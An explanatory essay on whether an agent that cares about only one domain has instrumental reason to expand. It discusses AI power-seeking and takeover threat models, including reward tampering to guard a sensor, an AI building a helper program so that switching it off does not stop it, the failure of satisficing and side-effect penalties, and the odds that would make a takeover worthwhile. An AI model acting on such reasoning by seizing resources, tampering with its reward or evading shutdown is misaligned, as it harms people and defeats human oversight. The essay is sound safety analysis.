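# Does caring only about protecting one domain imply expansion to secure it?

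## The argument that protecting one thing means controlling others

An agent, meaning anything that has goals and acts on them, may care about only one thing and still have reason to control much else. Whatever surrounds a planet or a national territory can threaten it or help defend it. Philosophers who write about artificial intelligence make this argument about machines, and scholars of international relations have long disputed a similar one about states. In both fields, people disagree about whether wanting safety leads an agent to expand and, if so, how far.

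In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined a superintelligence, an artificial agent far more capable than any human, that cares only about what happens on its home planet. Bostrom argued that it would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos. It could use the material to build computers that work out better ways of using the resources at home, and to build ever stronger defences around the planet. Expanding would require few resources, because a single successful von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself, could start the colonisation of a large part of the observable universe.

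The planet in this story is the agent's core, the one domain whose condition it cares about for its own sake. Everything else is the outside, which matters to the agent only through its effect on the core. Expansion means gaining control of land, matter, computing power or other agents in the outside. Bostrom's agent is narrowly concerned because its final goal, the thing it values for its own sake, concerns only the planet. Expansion, even to owning galaxies, is an instrumental goal, something it pursues only because it helps with a final one. Bostrom's everyday example of an instrumental goal is completing a tax return. People have no urge to fill one out, but they do so because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

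The tax return also illustrates the broader thesis behind the home-planet case, which Bostrom named instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, better technology and more resources, so an observer can predict something about an agent's conduct while knowing almost nothing about its final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made much the same argument at a conference in March 2008. The published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a chess-playing robot that, to serve its goal, resists being unplugged, breaks into other machines to copy itself and steals resources. The home planet is a harder test of the thesis, because distant matter should be least useful to an agent whose concerns are purely local. If even that agent has reason to collect it, few goals would fail to provide one.

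### What the argument needs

Bostrom made the case in one paragraph. Taken apart, it rests on four premises:

1. The core faces some risk, or the agent cannot rule out that it does.
2. Resources from the outside can lower that risk.
3. Acquiring them is cheap, measured by what the agent cares about.
4. The agent places no value on leaving the outside alone.

The premise about risk applies only to the defensive half of Bostrom's case. An agent that wants the best possible planet has a reason to expand even if nothing threatens the planet, because computers that search for better uses of it would still be worth building. An agent that just wants to keep the planet as it is has a reason to build only the defences.

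Whether outside resources help depends on the danger. A state that fears civil war gains little from a new province, which may contain more rebels. Expansion can also frighten others into arming. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which the measures one party takes to become safer make others less safe.

Bostrom's version of the argument depends mostly on resources being easy to acquire. He granted that returns to further defences might decline steeply, but he expected the effort needed to acquire resources to keep falling too. A tiny gain in safety still justifies an even smaller effort, so the process "might well continue indefinitely".

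That leaves indifference, which readers may overlook because most people are not indifferent. Omohundro wrote that a system collecting resources does not, to begin with, care whom it hurts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the point in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* compares humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, which are endangered because people want land and wood, although hardly anyone wishes them harm. On this account, sparing humanity would likewise require a powerful AI to give up fairly little, but the AI would need a reason to give up anything.

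That concession seems to me-too arguments for restraint more useful than it first looks.

If the gains from further expansion become tiny, even a slight preference for leaving others alone could outweigh them. Expansion would continue to the end only if the agent had no such preference.

### Limits of place, quantity, time and certainty

The home-planet agent's goal is limited to one place, but that does not limit how good or safe the agent wants the place to be. A satiable goal is limited in quantity, because limited resources can meet it in full, after which more adds nothing. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement gives the example of oxygen. A diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air do not keep stockpiling canisters.

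Even a goal that can be fully met can lead to endless effort. In a footnote, Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and acquire more resources for further checks. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises its expected success will continue as long as testing has no downside and no other action serves its goal better. Most people stop rechecking things because they have other things to do, but this agent has no other goal. It would stop if its goal counted the job as done at, say, 99 per cent confidence and gave no credit for further certainty.

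An agent's reason to expand also depends on how long it must protect its domain. An agent that must keep a planet safe for one year has no reason to build a probe that takes a thousand years to help. But if it must protect the planet forever, it might, as the supplement suggests, want defences against aliens who arrive millions of years from now.

Caring less about the distant future does not give an agent a deadline, as Bostrom explained in another footnote. Suppose a probe costs *c* at launch and yields a benefit *b* after a delay *d*, and the agent discounts the future at rate *r*. The present value of a launch at time *T* is e^(−rT) × (b·e^(−rd) − c). A later launch date shrinks this value but never changes its sign, so if the first probe is worth sending, an identical one is still worth sending a hundred million years later. If *r* is high enough, however, the discounted benefit falls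 below the cost and no probe is worth sending at any date.

Protecting a single planet can be an open-ended goal, even though it looks modest because there is only one planet to protect. Safety is a probability and extends over time, so the goal doesn't limit how safe the planet must be, or for how long, unless it includes an acceptable level of risk and an end date.

Real agents may also have several goals. Adding an insatiable preference to a satiable one makes the whole insatiable, as noted in the supplement. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers give AIs the things they want that are easy to provide, so that the AIs need not subvert anyone to get them. Its proponents acknowledge that an AI that also wants to disempower its developers could then devote itself entirely to doing so.

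### Three conclusions of rising strength

At a minimum, this implies that outside resources have some value to an agent that cares about only one domain. Showing that the agent will take some of them requires further argument, and showing that it will expand without limit and at others' expense requires much more.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes similar distinctions for artificial agents in general. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence treats usefulness as if it implied pursuit. Money would help Thorstad with many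 goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

The bank example does not apply to a narrowly concerned agent, which by definition has no such scruples. That agent would take any resource it found useful unless doing so would harm its goal more than help it. This conclusion depends heavily on the definition, though, and Thorstad doubts that developers will produce anything so single-minded by accident. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real power, but Thorstad is right that anyone who assumes an agent will be indifferent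 to everything outside its goal needs to argue for that separately.

The strongest conclusion also combines two claims, that an agent will expand and that it will control others, and the first can be true without the second. Bostrom's probes spread through a universe he assumes to be empty, so they take nothing from anybody. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the general point with a group ordering pizza. If everyone would go along with anyone's suggestion, each person has complete power over the toppings and nobody has lost any. When people want different things and will not defer, one person's power comes at least partly at the expense of others'. A protective agent then has two reasons to act against others: they may hold resources it could use, or they may themselves be the danger. The second is a motive for preventive action, which means attacking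 or disabling another party now because it may become dangerous later.

Tarsney remarks that an agent who finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible will especially want the power to protect itself against the few worst ones. But Tarsney also notes that even near-absolute power may not tempt an agent whose prospects without it are already very good. The guardian of a well-defended planet fits both descriptions, so whether it would expand depends largely on how much danger remains before it does.

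### The conditions Bostrom attached

Bostrom wrote about a singleton with mature technology, meaning an agent that has no significant rivals and can set global policy alone. He was much more cautious about agents that don't meet those conditions. Agents that cannot easily acquire resources or turn raw matter into useful infrastructure may often find expansion not worthwhile. The same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power, and a late starter may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom thought that if a superintelligence was unsure whether it had powerful rivals, strategic considerations might qualify his conclusions in important ways that nobody yet fully understood.

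These conditions fit poorly with a motive of protection. Expansion is easy in a world without rivals, but there the protected domain has also lost its most obvious enemy. Rivals make the danger real, but they also make expansion harder, and expanding may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Bostrom's argument avoids this problem by assuming that resources take almost no effort to acquire, so even a remote danger is reason enough to acquire them. Expansion by an agent with serious enemies needs a different justification, which weighs the greater danger against the greater effort and risk of expanding.

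### States as a comparison

States have faced that choice many times. Each has a territory, a population and a form of government to lose, and none can count on a higher authority for protection. International relations scholars call this lack of a higher authority anarchy, which does not necessarily mean disorder. Realists, who explain world politics largely through power and insecurity, apply their reasoning beyond modern countries. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) quotes the American political scientist John Mearsheimer as saying that the units could equally be tribes, gangs or empires, as long as they exist under anarchy. On that view, the same analysis might also apply to an artificial agent with no protector.

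The closest counterpart to Bostrom's agent is the security seeker, a state that wants to keep what it has and would expand only to be safer. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models states in roughly this way when it examines the case for racing to build superintelligence. It notes that advocates of the race want the United States to build superintelligence first to deny adversaries a decisive military advantage, and that they do not present this as a bid for hegemony. Their reasoning is again that a state should control something new so that nobody can use it against what the state already has.

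But few governments seek only security. A government that claims to be defending itself may also want farmland, trade or glory, and the generals and merchants who gain from a conquest seldom bear the losses. Expansion in the name of safety is therefore weak evidence that a concern for safety caused it.

Restraint is also hard to interpret. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared machines with states, using the example of the United States, which had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not use them to impose a world government. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine summary of the chapter, lists the restraints on states. They rarely gamble everything for the chance of more, their leaders must worry about factions on their own side, and conquest does enormous human and moral harm. Bostrom expected these restraints to limit a superintelligence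 less. If he was right, a state's decision not to expand is weak evidence of what a unified machine would do.

States also usually face rivals of comparable strength, a situation Bostrom set aside. Their record is therefore more relevant to an agent that shares the world with its equals than to his unopposed superintelligence. Tarsney thinks that in such a world, where no agent can hope for near-absolute power and seeking more power is very risky, instrumental convergence may reveal relatively little about how agents will behave.

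## Decision theory: how much outside control is worth having

An agent that cares only about its core can benefit from controlling things outside it, but each additional piece helps less. The agent should keep expanding only while the reduction in danger to the core outweighs the drawbacks of taking another piece. A small model shows where that stopping point lies and what moves it. The model is only an illustration, with a formula simple enough to solve by hand and numbers that aren't based on measurements.

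### A model of the choice

Say that the core is worth 1 to the agent and that *r* is the amount it holds outside, in whatever units suit the case, such as provinces or star systems. With no outside holdings, the agent loses the core with probability *p*. Holdings divide this risk by 1 + *r*, so the first unit halves it and each later unit helps less than the one before. Every unit costs *c*, expressed as a fraction of the core's worth, and creates a new danger *m* by provoking others. The expected loss is

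*L* = *p*/(1 + *r*) + *cr* + *mr*

A slight increase in *r* lowers the first term at the rate *p*/(1 + *r*)² and raises the other two at the rate *c* + *m*. The loss is smallest where the two rates are equal, which gives

*r* = √(*p*/(*c* + *m*)) − 1

If this number is negative, the agent does best with no holdings. That happens whenever *c* + *m* is greater than *p*, because even the smallest acquisition then loses more than it saves. The table assumes an initial risk of 10 per cent (*p* = 0.1).

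| Cost per unit (*c*) | Danger provoked per unit (*m*) | Best holdings (*r*) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 9 | 0.019 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 99 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.055 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.053 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |

If nobody reacts, making resources a hundred times easier to obtain raises the best holdings from 9 to 99. The number grows without limit only as *c* + *m* approaches zero. Bostrom assumed roughly this situation, with self-copying probes and an empty universe to send them into. Once others do react, the same change raises the best holdings only from 2.0 to 2.2. An agent with nervous neighbours therefore gains little from easier conquest unless it can also calm them or make them harmless.

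There is also a ceiling on what the outside is worth. Perfect safety would save the agent *p*, here a tenth of the core's value, so it would never give up more than that for the whole of the rest of the universe. (An agent that also wants to improve the core, as Bostrom's does, has a further reason to expand that the model leaves out.)

The formula does not include harm to outsiders. If an acquisition ruins a neighbour, a narrowly concerned agent counts only the damage it expects to its core from retaliation, and counts nothing if the neighbour cannot retaliate. A mild scruple changes the result a good deal. If the agent also counts each unit taken from others as a loss of 0.001, the best holdings in the second row of the table fall from 99 to about 9. They reach zero only if scruple, cost and provocation add up to at least *p*.

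Thorstad uses "rapid swamping" for the case in which an agent could value achieving its goal enough to outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity. An agent that wants as much as possible of something might reach that point easily. A guardian with a 10 per cent risk of losing its domain can gain at most 0.1 by removing that risk, so if it counted humanity's disempowerment as a loss of even 0.2, it would never consider the trade worthwhile. When an agent's goal is narrow, a weaker aversion to disempowering humanity is enough to deter it, but it must have some aversion.

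### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that outside resources can reduce every part of the risk. Suppose instead that nine of the ten percentage points come from faults within the core, such as civil war or a design error, which outside resources could not fix. Expansion can then reduce only the remaining point, so with *c* at 0.001 and no provocation, the best holdings fall from 9 to about 2.

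Provocation may also come all at once, if neighbours who tolerate a state within its borders treat its first annexation as proof that it will attempt more. In the first row of the table, expansion cuts the expected loss by 0.081, so an agent that expects its first move to add more danger than that will not expand. If the first move adds less, the agent will expand all the way to 9, because its neighbours are already alarmed. And if it can grow strong enough that resistance no longer matters, *m* falls as *r* rises, so an agent that would gain nothing from modest expansion might still gain from a very large one.

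Rivals may not be the only danger. Bostrom noted that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it. Distant outposts pose a similar problem, because the people or machines running them may develop goals other than protecting the home planet.

Finally, the model reduces fleets, provinces and alliances to one number. Tarsney proved that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, can rank every set of options an agent might face, so an observer who doesn't know what the core is sometimes can't tell which holdings would help more. Tarsney also assumes, as in the model, that the agent always picks the option with the best expected result, but he is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must do so.

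### A small risk over a long time

Suppose that something has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the core each year. The cumulative risk is about 0.01 per cent over a century and more than 99.99 per cent over ten million years.

The best amount to hold therefore depends on how long the agent must guard the core. Suppose two agents face the same annual risk, each unit of holdings costs 0.001, holding *r* units divides that risk by 1 + *r*, and nobody reacts. An agent that must guard the core for a century should hold nothing. One that must guard it for ten million years should hold about 94 units, and would still have a 10 per cent chance of losing the core.

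This comparison assumes that the agent spends resources on each unit only once, as it would for a probe that repairs itself. But garrisons and machinery need upkeep. If they need it every year, total upkeep grows with the horizon, as the total danger does, so a longer horizon adds much less to the case for expansion.

Discounting shortens the effective horizon. An agent that discounts at 3 per cent a year and wants to guard its core forever treats the one-in-a-million annual risk as a total risk of about 0.003 per cent, roughly what an agent without discounting would face over 33 years. It would not expand at a cost of 0.001 per unit, but it would hold nearly five units at a cost of one in a million per unit. Discounting therefore removes the incentive to expand only if the cost per unit of resources is high enough.

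Bostrom raised discounting because nothing travels faster than light, so an expanding agent's resources can grow only polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of the time elapsed. Exponential discounting shrinks the value of late gains faster than those resources grow. It still doesn't determine when expansion stops being worthwhile, because it shrinks late downsides and late benefits alike.

### Guarding a sensor

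The core can be much smaller than a planet. In *reinforcement learning*, a common way to train AI, software learns to act in ways that increase a numerical reward it receives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analysed an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from such rewards. They found that no observation can tell the agent whether its goal is the reward signal itself or whatever in the world the signal is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them.

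Cohen and Hutter explained the mechanism in The Conversation with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. An agent watches the display through a camera and receives the number as its reward. Its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded, so it can't tell which one determines its reward. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward then matches the paper, and from then on the agent works to maximise the number the camera records.

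Fixing a 1 in front of the camera would not be enough for the agent, because it wants the camera to keep recording a 1 forever, and asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference might damage the equipment. More energy can always reduce those risks a little further, so Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to want all the usable energy on Earth to protect its camera, which would leave none for people.

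In a companion essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defended the six assumptions behind this conclusion. In simplified form, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal.
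4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. Given enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
6. It can beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 explain why the agent would come to care about the camera, and assumptions 5 and 6 explain why it could take control. Its reason for wanting a fortress comes from the word "forever" rather than from any of these assumptions, so Cohen limits the claim to agents that plan over the long term. In the model, the long horizon raises *p*, and assumption 6 lowers *m* by making human resistance futile.

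Cohen concedes that the argument may not apply to particular agents. An AI that has seen only chessboards, for example, would find it far simpler to suppose that reward comes from winning at chess than from a memory cell in a computer, which breaks assumption 3. But if developers aren't trying to avoid the six assumptions, Cohen gives only a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent they build will break at least one. The figure is a personal judgement that Cohen describes as deliberately optimistic.

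Critics reply that an AI trained with rewards need not want reward at all. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another. It can do well only by working out what produces reward in each game and then pursuing it, so Cohen concludes that a system that excels in general must be trying to get reward. This is a good argument that very capable agents must be *able* to pursue reward, but weaker evidence that they would pursue it in every situation, indefinitely and at the expense of everything else. Thorstad adds that the recorded cases of AIs learning the wrong goal fall far short of such behavior, and that many depend on very simple systems.

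Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. If such an agent gains control of its reward signal, it can give itself the maximum reward. After that, it can gain only by making the reward channel safer, so it faces the same choices as the home-planet agent, but with a reward channel to protect instead of a planet.

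### The red car and the 32 paperclips

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. After painting it, the AI could still spend energy making extra sure that the car was red, and could build defences so that nobody would ever paint it blue.

Those are separate motives. Each check of the car reduces the AI's doubt about something that has already happened. The defences address what others may do later, and checking the car doesn't make future vandalism less likely.

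Bostrom's agent that has made 32 paperclips and keeps counting them has only the first motive. Suppose that after one careful count it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million. If adding a unit of equipment means giving up even a hundred-thousandth of the goal's value, then under the model the agent should stop. Bostrom avoided this result by stipulating that the agent has nothing better to do, so it gives up nothing by adding equipment.

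Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, makes a similar point about a later version of the story, in which an AI takes over the world to be sure that it has made a single paperclip. Carlsmith thinks this silly example is instructive because it shows how little Bostrom imagined an AI would have to give up to take over. Someone who cared about making one paperclip and also about spending the next week with family would not leave for a month of hacking and construction to become slightly surer of the paperclip, because they would lose that week with their family.

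A car that must stay red forever is harder to dismiss in this way, because checking doesn't reduce the danger to it. But the supplement's example still works only if the AI has no other use for its energy, or has so much that it wouldn't miss what it used to defend the car.

### Deadlines

A deadline can remove the incentive to seek outside control. Carlsmith's example is an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. If it can't take over the world and use the result in that time, a takeover wouldn't help it fetch the coffee. A deadline gives less protection as agents become faster at acquiring and using power.

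The agent must also stop caring about the outcome once the deadline passes, and an instruction to hurry does not ensure this. An AI told to bring coffee "as soon as possible" will bring it promptly, but it can then spend the rest of time confirming that it did. If only the next five minutes count, no check or defence after that can change how well the agent has done.

An off-switch is a poor substitute for a limited time horizon. Cohen argues that a long-term agent could set up a helper program before anyone noticed, and that switching off the original would then leave a powerful system guarding the reward channel of a computer that is no longer running. An agent that cares only about what happens through Friday has no reason to build a helper that lasts longer than that.

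However, people seldom want protection to end on a fixed date. One compromise would be a series of guardians, each of which cares about the core for a single year. If the annual risk to the core were one in a million, no guardian would expand unless the downside of acquiring each unit of resources were less than a millionth of the core's value. But no guardian would start building a defence that takes ten years, either. This arrangement limits expansion by neglecting slow dangers, and it would almost certainly lose the core over ten million years.

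It is uncertain how often developers will want AIs with long horizons. In a later essay, Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for AIs that optimise over unlimited time, and thinks many useful tasks are too short for large-scale resource gathering to be worthwhile. But some tasks take longer, such as helping a company grow for five years or managing a pension. An AI might also acquire an unlimited horizon by accident, for instance by learning to minimise harm in the distant future as well as the present.

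### "Good enough" thresholds

An agent could also stop expanding once the core is safe enough. Whether this removes the incentive to expand depends on the threshold. In the first row of the table, an agent that accepts an expected loss of at most 0.02 still has to acquire more than six units, compared with nine for an agent that minimizes expected loss. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.1 doesn't need to acquire any, because its expected loss with no holdings is already 0.1.

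But every amount from 0 to 99 units also meets the looser standard. Under the threshold, the agent no longer has a reason to expand, but it has no reason to refrain either. Its behavior then depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a lazy AI might build an AI that is not lazy, or modify itself. They compare it to a very lazy person, who seems safe to be around until that person sees an easy way to create a hard-working servant. Their shorter page *Can we just make it lazy?* puts the claim technically: "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium", where satisficing means settling for a result that is good enough. They expect training against excessive effort to produce only a superficial fix, which would fail before the AI became capable enough to cure cancer.

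The servant example makes a convincing case that a satisficer could build a tireless servant, but it doesn't show that one usually would. For a short task, building the servant may be more work than doing the job. Delegation saves much more effort when the job is to guard something forever. The prediction about surface patches rests on the claim that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for a mind than "push a little, and build nothing that pushes harder". Yudkowsky and Soares infer this from past research and offer no direct test of it.

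A designer could fill the gap by specifying how the agent chooses. A *quantiliser* picks at random from the better actions in an ordinary range, such as those a human might take, and few ordinary actions involve conquest. Cohen accepts that the fortress argument might not apply to such an agent but worries that the method severely limits what it can do.

### Penalties for side effects

Another proposal is to penalize the agent for changing the world. In the model, this adds a penalty to *c* + *m*, and expansion stops being worthwhile once the total reaches *p*. Since *p* is a probability, a penalty equal to the value of the whole core for each unit would always be enough. But a penalty that high would discourage even basic precautions, such as putting a lock on the door, so designers would want a lower one. If the danger is large or the horizon long, a lower penalty would reduce the incentive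 to expand without removing it.

The penalty also has to measure the right thing. To discourage irreversible damage, a 2018 proposal by Krakovna and colleagues rewards an agent for keeping some safe state of the world, such as the starting state, within reach. Cohen objects that control over the world would help the agent do this. The agent now has a second thing to protect, and anyone who might put that state out of reach becomes a threat. Cohen concludes that an advanced agent under this rule almost certainly would not leave the world alone.

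That conclusion assumes the agent is strong enough to control the world at little risk. For a weaker agent, the best way to keep the starting state within reach might be to do very little. Still, the objection identifies a real fault in the design. Rewarding the agent for preserving a condition of the world gives it a new reason to acquire more, whereas penalizing its own acquisitions discourages each one.

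### When expansion endangers the thing it protects

The most natural objection to the paperclip and red-car stories is that taking over the world is a dangerous way to look after something small. If an AI must deliver a fixed number of paperclips every year, a few thousand recounts make the chance that it has miscounted this year's batch negligible. Seizing the planet's resources to count again could provoke human resistance or cause an unforeseen disaster, and either might stop next year's production. These outcomes may be unlikely, but they are more likely than a miscount. In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett likewise argued that taking over the world by violence has drawbacks.

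In this case *m* exceeds *p*, and it removes the incentive completely. It works best against endless checking, because the doubt that drives the checking keeps falling while the danger of a seizure does not.

The objection is less reliable when outsiders are the danger. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that even an AI with a satiable goal might regard humans as a threat, especially since they could build a rival superintelligence. The agent then has to weigh the risk of leaving them alone against the risk of expanding. The objection also doesn't apply to an agent that can expand without anyone noticing or being able to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI content with a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and could make the planet uninhabitable by taking the nearest materials first.

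### How good the odds must be

So far, we have assumed that the agent can increase its safety in small, reliable steps. A bid for control over others is more often a gamble. Carlsmith's framework sets out the conditions that must hold for an AI to take that gamble rationally.

Some of the conditions concern the agent itself. It must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them for long enough, and the plans it considers must include ones for gaining power. It must also care, at least in part, about what happens in the world over a period long enough to gain that power and use it. An agent that cares about only one domain easily meets the conditions about motives if its concern extends far into the future or has no time limit.

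The remaining conditions concern incentives. Carlsmith lists how satisfied the agent would be with its best peaceful option, how much it values the result of a successful takeover, how strongly it objects to what a takeover would require, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. If the agent has many routes to power, its objections may do little to deter it, because it can look for a route it doesn't object to.

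Suppose that a guardian's core has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if the guardian stays at home and a 99 per cent chance if it wins control, and that a failed attempt means losing the core. Ignoring other drawbacks, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.90/0.99, or about 91 per cent. If the core is already 99.99 per cent safe and control would make it 99.9999 per cent safe, the required chance of success rises above 99.99 per cent.

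A narrow goal greatly changes which risks are worth taking. An agent that would get ten times as much of what it wants by winning should gamble whenever its chance of success is above one in ten, even if failure would leave it with nothing. A guardian has little to gain and could lose the whole core, so it should attempt a takeover only if success is nearly certain or failure would do the core little harm. Failure does little harm when a probe breaks down in empty space, but not when an attack on a strong neighbour fails.

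The prospect of destroying the territory they want can deter ordinary conquerors, but it may not deter a guardian. Carlsmith observes that someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom may not want it if the only way to get it is to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland. A guardian never wanted the kingdom for itself, so it may be content with an empty wasteland next door as long as the fallout doesn't reach its core.

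Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover depends heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. An AI in that position faces almost no danger of failure, so even a slight benefit is enough to make takeover worthwhile. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence could be in that position if progress is very fast. But he considers it far from certain, because the first superintelligence would emerge among other AIs only somewhat weaker than itself, some of them guarding against it.

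Other agents can discourage a guardian from trying to expand by making the attempt more likely to fail. They can also leave its core secure, so that it needs a higher chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. These two aims can conflict, because a neighbour that arms itself to make an attack hopeless may also give the guardian more reason to fear for its core if it does not expand.

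## Formal theorems about agents indifferent to what lies outside their concern

The calculations so far assumed that an agent will use outside resources if they help its core. Several researchers have tried to prove when this follows from rational choice. The proof closest to the home-planet case is in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote it partly to answer people who expect a powerful AI to ignore humanity, for instance because the universe has plenty of resources elsewhere.

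### A universe divided into regions

The model splits the universe into *n* regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. The agent also holds a pool of resources, meaning anything that makes more actions possible, such as energy, machines or the means to reach a distant region. It sends resources from the pool to the regions, and what it sends to a region determines what it can do there. Each region then returns some resources, which may be more or fewer than it received. Resources the agent does not send stay in the pool.

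The agent's utility, a number for how good it finds an outcome, has a separate term for each region:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the state of region *i* when the agent stops acting; earlier states do not affect *U*. The agent follows the feasible plan that maximizes *U*. It is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ has the same value in every state, so its actions there matter only through the resources it gains. A narrowly concerned agent is indifferent to every region except its core.

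An action is null if it produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action gives back at least the resources it used and at least one action is not null. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it needs only resources that the other plan leaves free.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the idea with solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Their definition is stricter than this example, because it requires every step to return what it used. The theorem would have to be slightly more general to cover a probe that uses up fuel at launch and gains resources centuries later.

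### Why an indifferent agent takes what it can use

The main lemma concerns an agent following a plan *b* that takes only null actions in region *i*. Suppose there is a cheap lunch *a* in region *i* that is compatible with *b*. Let *c* be the plan that follows *a* in region *i* and *b* everywhere else. Then *c* is feasible, and if the agent is indifferent to region *i*, *U*(*c*) = *U*(*b*).

The proof goes through the plan one step at a time. Region *i* never adds anything to the pool under *b* and never takes anything out under *c*. So at every step, the agent following *c* has at least the resources it would have had under *b*, and can do everything *b* requires in the other regions. Those regions end up in the same states as under *b*, and the agent is indifferent to the state of region *i*.

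Therefore, if a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal plan, some optimal plan takes a non-null action in that region. This result is weak because leaving the region alone may be just as good, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify how the agent breaks ties.

A second theorem covers cases where the resources are useful. Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without using resources from region *i*. Suppose a cheap lunch in region *i* would supply the resources for a plan *b* elsewhere, with *U*(*b*) > *u*. Then every optimal plan takes a non-null action in region *i*. This is because the agent assigns region *i* a constant value *k*, so the cheap lunch and *b* together yield *U*(*b*) + *k*, which exceeds *u* + *k*, the most that a plan with only null actions in region *i* can yield.

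A third theorem allows for some concern about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ in value by Δ, the conclusion still holds as long as *U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ. A large enough gain elsewhere therefore outweighs a small concern for the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics is simple and will look trivial to anyone who already found the informal argument obvious. It is useful because it makes the assumptions easy to inspect.

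### The Bit Universe

Their own example is a toy world in which each region is a row of *m* bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 turns it into X permanently and yields one unit of energy. Spending a unit of energy changes a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by how much it cares about each region.

In a simple example, an agent cares about one region of three bits, which is set to 000, and gets one point for each 1 there. It is indifferent to a second three-bit region, which is set to 101. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn one of its own bits to change another, and ends with one point. If it burns all three bits in the second region, it can change its own to 111 and get three points. In the notation of the theorems, *u* is 1 and *U*(*b*) is 3, so every optimal plan burns something in the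 second region. This would be true even if the agent cared about that region, as long as Δ was less than 2.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also consider an agent that is indifferent to one region and cares about all the others. They prove that if those others contain at least *m* zeros, every optimal plan burns all the bits in the neglected region, or all but one. Suppose a plan left two bits there unburned. If a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to change that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained, the agent must have burned some bits it cared about, and would have done better to burn the two unburned bits instead.

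An agent may still interfere with a region it cares about. Suppose there are three regions with one bit each. A 1 is worth one point in the first region, two in the second and three in the third, and the bits are now 1, 0 and 0. The best plan uses up the second bit to change the third to a 1, for a total of four points. The agent leaves the first bit alone because it is already a 1, even though a 1 is worth least there. If people lived in these regions, their safety would depend on whether they happened to want 1s too.

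### One core among many regions

The agent in that proof cares about every region except one, so the result changes considerably for an agent that cares about only one region.

Suppose the core reads 000 and is surrounded by a hundred regions of three bits each. The agent needs three units of energy, so once it has burned three of the 300 outside bits, its core is perfect. It has to burn some outside bits, but the second theorem doesn't force it into any particular region, because the other ninety-nine could supply all the energy it needs. It is free to burn the remaining 297 bits, but gains nothing by doing so.

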